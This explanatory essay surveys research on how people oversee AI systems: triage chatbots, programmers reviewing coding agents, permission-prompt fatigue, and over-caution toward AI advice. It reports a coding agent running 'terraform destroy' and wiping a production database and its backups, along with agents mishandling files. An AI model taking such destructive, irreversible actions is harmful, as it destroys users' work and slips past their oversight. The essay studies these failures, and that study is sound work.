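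OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 medical scenarios and tested the tool on 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race or insurance. The tool under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. According to *CARE-Bench*, it also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that needed only home care.

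The 51.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the figure represents 33 of 64 responses, all to versions of only four scenarios. Two of the scenarios described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The chatbot also had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions.

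Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the original wording of those four scenarios to six other models, which under-triaged 17% of the time. When they rewrote the scenarios as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. Every answer in that 50% told the patient to see someone the same day, but the scoring required going to the emergency department immediately. Many free-text answers also told patients to seek more urgent care depending on something they should check or report. A same-day appointment may be too late for a worsening asthma attack, but it is much better advice than staying at home. The study did not test ChatGPT Health, so its results don't show that ChatGPT Health triages safely.

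Patients can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to identify doubtful triage decisions. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and expressed high confidence every time, as they did in 95.6% of all their ratings.

### Do patients follow the advice?

A chatbot's triage error harms people only if they act on it, and people often don't use what a chatbot tells them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to imagine facing at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

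| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Some of the loss occurred because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. But the chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations or slightly more, so participants adopted a correct suggestion no more than about half the time. Participants were also poor at choosing between suggestions. On average, 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were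 right, compared with 34.0% of those the chatbots mentioned.

Bean and colleagues describe two people who told chatbots about very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that the other had received the opposite advice. One participant deliberately withheld some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

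The experiment shows that people often fail to benefit from good advice, but it did not separately measure how often they follow dangerous advice. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted four in five wrong answers to reasoning puzzles, though that rate may not carry over to medicine. Someone who is actually ill might reject false reassurance because their symptoms are getting worse or their family is urging them to see a doctor. They might also accept it more readily because they want to hear that nothing is wrong.

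Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now far behind the best models. But better medical knowledge alone would not have fixed much of what went wrong, because the models could already identify the conditions. A newer chatbot would have to be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out and at making its main recommendation hard to overlook.

### Documented harm

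In 2025, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk published the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital believing a neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks there with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so they could not know what it had said or whether he had misunderstood it.

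NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that Sánchez cites. These claims are allegations, and the AI may turn out to have played no part.

Such reports prove that serious harm can happen, but not how often. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI said about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health for health information. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed, that would be 40 people a day, or nearly 15,000 a year. At one in a billion, it would be about 15 a year, and a handful of published cases is compatible with either rate.

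Published cases are also unusual. Bromide poisoning is now so rare that doctors looked for an explanation and asked about the man's diet. If someone with chest pain accepts a chatbot's reassurance and dies of a heart attack at home, the death looks like any other from a heart attack. Case reports leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help in time, so they can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

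### Who can check, and who finds out?

Clinicians are usually better able to check the AI, but patients are more certain to experience the result. The table gives a rough comparison.

| User | Can they check the AI? | Do they find out if it was wrong? | How soon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse with an early-warning score | Yes, by examining the patient | Often, if the patient gets worse | Minutes to days |
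| Radiologist reading screening scans | Partly, by searching the image | Only if someone traces a later cancer back to the scan | Months to years |
| Doctor using a chatbot for a diagnosis | Partly, with tests and reference works | Sometimes, if the patient comes back | Days to years |
| Patient using a chatbot for triage | Seldom, without seeing a clinician | They suffer the result but may blame the illness | Hours to years |

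Seeing outcomes one at a time isn't enough to judge a system. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff could see the false alerts but had no easy way to notice that the model hadn't flagged most of the patients who developed sepsis.

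A screening programme can track outcomes better by keeping records of every scan and following the women for years. The final figures from the Swedish trial came out more than three years after the last woman joined. No comparable system exists for patients who use chatbots. The company has the conversation but usually doesn't learn what happened to the patient, and the hospital that treats the patient may never see the conversation, as in the bromide case.

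## How well do people check the work of AI agents?

People give an AI agent a goal instead of a question. If a programmer asks for a bug fix, a coding agent reads the program, plans a change, edits files, runs commands and tests the result, repeating these steps until it finishes or gets stuck. The programmer decides whether to approve the agent's actions and whether to accept the finished work. Either decision can cover a great deal that the programmer never sees. Clicking "don't ask again" approves every later command of that kind, and the finished program may be the result of thousands of steps.

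Agents also work alone for longer than they used to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of the turns taken by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, ended within about 45 seconds. But the longest 1 in 1,000 turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes in January 2026. Software work made up nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic sampled from its business customers, and most research on supervising agents concerns programmers. Programmers can check an agent's work more easily than a patient can check a chatbot's answers, because they can run the code and see whether it works.

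### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers use that advantage. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did two rounds of three short tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote one small piece of a program. In each round, one piece was correct, one had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and one failed the checks, with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

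One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen a balance of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the error.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower when they missed a defect than when they resolved one. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect. It averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairs.

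The table follows the 71 attempts at a task with a silent defect.

| What participants did | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted test. Only six attempts relied on the required checks alone, so participants rarely just accepted the code. The most common failure was in 23 attempts where participants went beyond the required checks but made only general ones, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to review its own work. These checks had little chance of exposing the defect. In five attempts, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

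Before the second round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then checked about as often but understood the results better, recognising 54% of the silent defects, up from 31%. This fits experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people learned about a bad adviser only when they received the right answers. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant got the feedback.

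People with more skill in Python resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, as one would expect if people who use agents seldom find out which of the work they accepted was wrong.

### How long does a warning last?

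Participants who got the silent defect immediately after the visible failure resolved 12 of 24 (50%), while those who got one correct task in between resolved only 1 of 11 (9%). The first group had 12 people and the second had six, and two more successes in the second group would have raised its rate to 27%. Difficulty also varied by task, with participants resolving 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, but the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

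Participants who got the silent defect before that round's visible failure resolved it 39% of the time, so seeing a failure may not have made people much more vigilant. The low figure after a correct task is more surprising. Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive but not conclusive. If the pattern holds up, a single good result can undo the effect of a failure, and someone whose agent fails visibly once in 1,000 tasks would be off guard nearly all the time.

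Real supervisors could do better than these participants, one of whom said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem worth much effort. They could also do worse, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and two of every three tasks in the study contained a defect.

### Approving actions

An agent can delete files or expose a password while writing a correct program, so reading the finished code is not enough. Many agents therefore ask for permission before they run certain commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about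 more incidents and also face more permission prompts.

Approval prompts often give users little information about what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. It also examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved an uninformative prompt (a few reports involved both). The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky either habit is.

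Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not by itself show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous commands will approve 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because plans are easier to understand than commands and people more often have an opinion about them.

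Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice dangerous commands. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the 5% rate, a developer who checked 1,000 prompts for ten seconds each would work for almost three hours and have a one-in-20 chance of stopping the one dangerous command among them.

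The testers' own files were not at risk, and people protecting their own work might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. The decline during a session is still worrying, although boredom with a paid test may explain some of it.

People may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, rather than trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. A product that takes 50 approvals as a sign that the user wants the next one to be automatic could be relying on approvals the user gave without reading the requests.

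### How an agent deleted a database

A disastrous action can look much like a routine one. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code deleted the database behind an online course platform in February 2026 (also covered in Fortune, 2026).

Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases. Terraform keeps a file listing what it manages, and Grigorev had left that file on an old computer. Without it, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items, stopped the process and told the agent to remove only the duplicates.

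While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of items. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. It then said it would run "terraform destroy", because removing the items through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. This "looked logical" to Grigorev, who let it go ahead. The command deleted everything listed in the old file, including two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours later.

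The agent's reasoning would have been sound if the file had listed only the duplicates. The command was dangerous because of the file Terraform would read, which neither the command nor the agent's explanation identified. A prompt asking whether to run "terraform destroy" would have given Grigorev no new information. A list of what the command would delete would have included the database, and reading it would have taken minutes. Under the checking rule, even a small chance of losing the database would have justified that time.

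Grigorev had caught the first mistake about an hour earlier, so the problem was not simply inattention. Catching it may have made the rest feel like tidying up. Grigorev accepts the blame for over-relying on the agent and on untested backups, and now personally reads every plan and runs every destructive command.

### Twice as many changes, no more reversals

Finished code may also be getting less human attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people can review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2,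 and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

The number of reviewers did not keep up with the number of changes, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The median reviewer commented on about as many changes as before and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
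| A review containing a human's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. If anything, it fell slightly. It would be easy to conclude that the missing reviews had been unnecessary, but a reversal happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. So

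share reversed = share defective × share of defects noticed × share of noticed defects undone.

A flat reversal rate can't rule out a rise in unnoticed defects. Suppose that 4% of changes were defective at first, people noticed half of the defects, and they reversed half of the changes in which they noticed one. They would reverse 1% of all changes. If the defective share then doubled to 8% while people noticed only a quarter of the defects, they would still reverse 1%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed defect would have risen from 2% to 6%. With each developer submitting twice as many changes, that would be six times as many unnoticed defects per developer. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened.

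Reversals are better at revealing changes that break something quickly and obviously. If AI-written code had started to crash the product, reversals would probably have become more common. He et al. therefore treat their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say it misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. It would also miss a security hole that nobody exploits for three years.

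Other figures from the company are also ambiguous. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. But after adjusting for differences between developers, the researchers estimated that bug fixes had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. Reviewers commented slightly more on AI-written changes than on comparable changes by the same developer, and took about 20% longer to finish reviewing them. The reviews the company lost may have caught little, but testing that would require inspecting a sample of the unreviewed changes.

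*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Some of those contributors may have checked the code carefully before submitting it, but the records would not show this.

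### Is less step-by-step approval a loss of oversight?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies build and deploy agents makes good supervision harder. Agents produce plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can follow, and they ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. Supervisors also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at judging it, which the paper describes as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument extends Bainbridge's about industrial plants to people who approve an agent's work all day.

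Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor supervision could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then check even less carefully, and the developer would see only a rising approval rate.

This position paper presents the loop as a possibility, and most of its evidence that people lose skills comes from other uses of AI and automation. *Looks Fine to Me* does not support the strongest version of the argument. People with more experience of agents were no worse at resolving silent defects, though a modest decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 36. Anthropic's tester study is better evidence for the narrower claim that approving one prompt after another reduces people's attention within a single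 session.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas with an agent the user has to authorise actions while following a plan that is still unfolding. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.

Another view is that people are already adapting sensibly. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. On this view, effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and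 requiring humans to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

If people refuse only one dangerous command in seven, or one in 20 late in a session, they lose little protection by giving up approval prompts. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about eight in every 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and a person could read eight prompts properly.

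The usage data do not show that interrupting an agent is effective, however. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, in 32% of cases. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to do the next step themselves. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions people stopped or allowed. Users also have more occasion to interrupt an agent that doesn't pause for approval, and people who disliked working this way may have given up long before their 750th session.

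To step in, a user needs a sign that something is wrong and enough time to act on it, and a silent defect gives no sign. Grigorev saw the agent announce the command, thought it was reasonable and discovered the problem only when the platform was down. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The typical error occurred about 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it showed in the result was another 67% of the run. A supervisor who waited for something to look wrong would often have been too late. Yet in 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, so someone who read it closely might have caught the problem. The study traced only failed runs, so these figures don't measure how often agents recover from early mistakes.

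When actions are easy to undo and their results are easy to see, stepping in when needed is probably as safe as approving each step, and it takes much less effort. Only approval beforehand can prevent a harmful deletion or payment, and only if the person can see what the action will do. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo it. Nobody seems to have measured how often people who let an agent run freely stop a harmful action in time, compared with people who approve every step.

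## When does caution become excessive?

Grigorev's extra care after losing the database seems proportionate, because destructive commands are few and one of them can wipe out years of work. A programmer who heard the story and gave up coding agents, or checked every harmless command with the same care, would probably lose more than the added safety is worth.

| Form | Example | How to recognise it |
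| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding a system that is safer than the alternative | A patient stops using the medicines assistant and guesses instead | The alternative has the higher expected loss |
| Checking beyond what the check can prevent | A patient sees a doctor after the pharmacist has approved the drugs | The check costs more than the extra loss it prevents |
| Overriding correct advice | A doctor rejects an AI's correct diagnosis | Over all such disagreements, overriding costs more than following |

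A single outcome can't show that someone was too cautious, and even a long list of outcomes can mislead. The pharmacist in the earlier example catches 90% of the medicines assistant's errors but wrongly warns against one harmless pair in 100. A patient should heed this pharmacist's warning against a pair the assistant called safe, even though the assistant is right in 99% of such cases because its errors are so rare. Ignoring the warning carries a 0.9% chance of an error that costs $100,000 on average, or about $890 in expected loss. Heeding it usually means going without a harmless drug, at an expected cost of about $400. Anyone who only counted mistakes would think this patient far too cautious, but heeding the warning would be excessive only if a wrong "safe" answer cost less than about $44,000 on average.

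### Caution after a real failure

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 99% chance that the assistant errs once in 100,000 answers and a 1% chance that it errs once in 1,000. Given those beliefs, a call to the pharmacist is worth about $1.80 and costs $5, so the patient doesn't call. If the assistant's first answer then turns out to be wrong, that one error can justify years of extra checking.

An error is 100 times as likely from the worse assistant, so the patient should now consider the two possibilities about equally likely. That raises the value of the call to about $46. It takes about 3,000 correct answers to bring the value back below $5, which is more than eight years at one question a day.

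The patient may still be better off keeping the assistant after the failure. They should now expect an error about once in 2,000 answers. If they would otherwise guess, and would guess wrongly once in 1,000 times, abandoning the assistant would double their risk of error.

### Dangers people only hear about

Most people learn about AI's worst failures from the news, and people tend to give rare events too much weight when someone describes them. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted a formula to the way people choose between described gambles. For losses, a typical person treats a probability p as if it were roughly

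w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69).

If p is one in 10,000, the weight w(p) is about 17 in 10,000. A patient who weighed the assistant's error rate this way might skip the pharmacist and go straight to a doctor. The visit costs $150 and prevents about $10 of expected loss, but it would seem to the patient to prevent about $170.

This stretches the formula well beyond its evidence, which came from gambles with probabilities of 1% or more. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people either exaggerate very unlikely events or ignore them, which may be closer to how people treat AI. Someone can disregard a small risk for years, then read one frightening story and refuse to use the system. The story usually reports a failure without saying how many uses went well, so the reader can't tell how far to adjust.

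### Errors people see for themselves

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is about people who choose a human forecaster over a better statistical one. In its first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer and forecast how well past business students had done. Before the real test, some saw how 15 of a statistical model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how their own had turned out, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

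People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own errors did not significantly discourage people from choosing their own forecasts. The same pattern appeared when participants chose between the model and another person, so pride in their own forecasts doesn't fully explain it.

The table compares how often participants thought the forecasts would earn the bonus with how often the forecasts earned it.

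| | Model | Participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate by people who had seen neither | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who had seen only the model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Estimate by people who had seen both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual share | 18% | 14% |

Seeing the model fail made people's opinion of it more accurate. Those who saw only the model's performance went wrong mainly by continuing to overrate their own. The choices of people who had seen both are harder to justify, because on average they still thought the model was slightly better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it.

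The model also missed its target more than 80% of the time, so the study doesn't show how people react to one failure in 10,000 uses. Later work has found many people who prefer machines. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises research that found both appreciation and aversion, with aversion often stronger among experts.

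Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found little difference between people's responses to AI and human advice. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst. Young members of the public switched answers 12.1% of the time with the AI and 11.1% with the human. For cadets at West Point, the American military academy, the rates were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither gap was statistically significant. Testing mattered more to the cadets, who switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively. Participants read about their advisers' testing but didn't see them make mistakes, so the results don't rule out a special dislike of machines that people have seen fail.

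In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. People who had seen one error bid an average of 27 cents, and people who had seen five bid 21 cents. If the tool had worked as well for them as it did in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 cents to the second. Bids fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20, and the people who had seen the better tool undervalued it most. They may have doubted their own ability to write the prompts. The study didn't include a human alternative, so it doesn't show whether people would have forgiven a person more readily.

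People may also judge a system by how frightening its error was. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), participants rated a simulated AI that was supposed to mark every person near a railway line. Where those people stood in relation to the tracks affected the ratings more than any other factor, although Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people saw at most one false alarm among 14 images, and their trust depended on when the error came and how serious it was.

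Severity should affect whether someone uses a system, but only through the expected loss L. A severe error is no better evidence of a high failure rate p than a trivial one with the same cause, so someone who raises both L and p because a failure was frightening counts its severity twice.

### Why avoidance lasts

People repeat what has gone well and drop what has gone badly, so they stop collecting evidence about the things they have come to think are bad. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March named this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either.

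Suppose a chatbot gives an obviously bad answer once in 20 times, and users quit if at least two of their first ten answers are bad. About 9% of users will quit after seeing a failure rate of 20% or more, and because they have stopped using the chatbot, they will never find out that they were unlucky. Another 60% will see no bad answer in the first ten and may think the chatbot is perfect, but they will keep using it and revise that view as they see errors. Unjustified pessimism therefore lasts longer than unjustified optimism.

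When failures are silent, users who are optimistic about an AI system don't learn from them. Users can then split into a group that gave up after one visible failure and a group that has never noticed any, and neither group's view of the system's reliability becomes more accurate.

Avoiding AI systems does more damage when they are improving quickly. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 would have missed the sharp fall in failures that Potts and Sudhof found in newer models.

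### A higher standard for machines

People often want machines to be much safer than the humans they replace. In a 2019 study by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, Chinese respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from three studies with 4,566 people. They attributed the demand partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average.

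Most drivers can correctly believe they are safer than average if a reckless or drunk minority causes a large share of crashes, although half of all drivers are still worse than the median. A sober, rested driver who switched to a self-driving car exactly as safe as the average driver would then be taking on more risk. The public also has a reason to want a higher standard, because one software fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day.

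Waiting can also do harm. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared a policy of allowing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with a policy of waiting until they were nearly perfect. Allowing them early saved more lives in almost all the futures they modelled, and hundreds of thousands more in some. However, the model assumed that the cars would keep improving. If an early series of crashes turned the public against the technology for a decade, allowing the cars early could lead to more deaths than waiting.

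### Fear of blame

Professionals deciding whether to follow an AI's advice also have to consider who will be blamed if the decision turns out badly. In a survey that Dhruv Khullar and colleagues published in 2021, 57% of American doctors and 66% of the public thought a doctor should be liable for an error made with medical AI. This might make doctors reject unusual AI advice, since standard treatment is easier to defend in court.

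Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to each judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for following the advice than for rejecting it. But when it had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Doctors may therefore have less reason than they think to override AI out of fear of jurors.

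Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided against the radiologist if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. In the brain-bleed case, jurors were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI's flags were false.

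Those verdicts were hypothetical, but they suggest that a radiologist who dismisses an AI's alarm takes a legal risk, while one who makes the same mistake as the AI is fairly safe. When most of a program's flags are false, as with the clot detector, a radiologist who wants to avoid blame will order follow-up tests for patients who don't need them. The same radiologist has little legal reason to check the scans that the program cleared, so fear of blame can lead to too much caution about flagged scans and too little about the rest.

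### What excessive caution costs

Experiments can directly measure how much accuracy is lost when people override an AI, by comparing the AI alone with people who have the final say. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people written statements, some of them lies, along with the verdicts of a simulated lie detector. One version of the detector was right 89% of the time. Given a randomly chosen true statement and a randomly chosen lie, it rated the true one as more truthful 90% of the time. When people could adjust its ratings, the second figure fell to 76%.

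Participants disagreed most with the detector when it confidently accused someone of lying. Reluctance to accuse is often decent and sensible, since a false accusation can be worse than a missed lie. But giving every speaker the same extra benefit of the doubt would have left the 90% score unchanged, because the statements would have stayed in the same order. The score fell because people reordered the statements, usually for the worse. With a poor detector, involving people made no significant difference.

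If overriding good advice is harmful, general warnings to be sceptical might backfire. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to sort images into two categories, first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time, except in a middle stretch where its accuracy fell in steps to 45%. Some participants received neutral instructions, while others were told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

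The warning did not help overall. Advice improved participants' d′, a measure of how well they told the categories apart, by 0.89 with neutral instructions and 0.85 with the warning. That difference is tiny and could be due to chance. In one of the four sub-experiments, the warning seemed to help. The clearer result is that warned participants gained less from correct advice (1.4 against 1.5), while wrong advice hurt both groups almost equally. With a system that is right 99.99% of the time, nearly all advice is correct, so this kind of scepticism would make people gain slightly less from almost every answer, with very little benefit in return.

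Participants' reported trust in the AI fell while it was performing poorly and stayed lower afterwards. Yet they did as well with the AI after that period as before it, another sign that people can complain about a machine's errors and keep using it.

Skilled, motivated people can use AI advice very well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams. On one type of question, each team gave an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems and then chose a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Teams missed good advice in 3.9% of the 998 cases where their first answer was wrong and an AI had the right one. They took harmful advice in 1.7% of the 666 cases where their first answer was right.

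That is about 39 missed opportunities and 11 harmful switches. About 30 of the 39 came from teams that were confident in their wrong answer. In about 20 of them, one of the two AIs had given the same wrong answer as the team. Those teams were hardly averse to AI, since they rejected one AI's correct answer when the other AI's answer matched their own.

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by avoiding a risk concerns travel after the attacks of September 2001, when many Americans avoided flying and some drove instead. Gerd Gigerenzer first estimated that this caused about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of that year, and later estimated about 1,500 over twelve months. The later estimate is about six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

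Gigerenzer compared monthly road deaths with those of previous years, so his estimate includes any extra deaths that had other causes. Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that the increase was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and that stress and impaired driving explained it better than a switch from planes to cars. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that deaths had risen most in the regions where driving had increased most. Garrick Blalock and colleagues attributed as many as 2,300 road deaths to the attacks. I trust the direction of these estimates more than any of the totals.

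Travellers in September 2001 also could not know whether more attacks were coming. But Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated that attacks on that scale would have had to occur about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving. Avoiding planes for a week or two was understandable, but driving long distances instead for a year was much harder to justify.

### Should a cautious passenger take a driverless taxi?

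Waymo, the largest American driverless-taxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026. But in July, David Harkey of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told WTOP that driverless vehicles had covered too few miles to be compared with human drivers, and that gathering enough data could take several more years.

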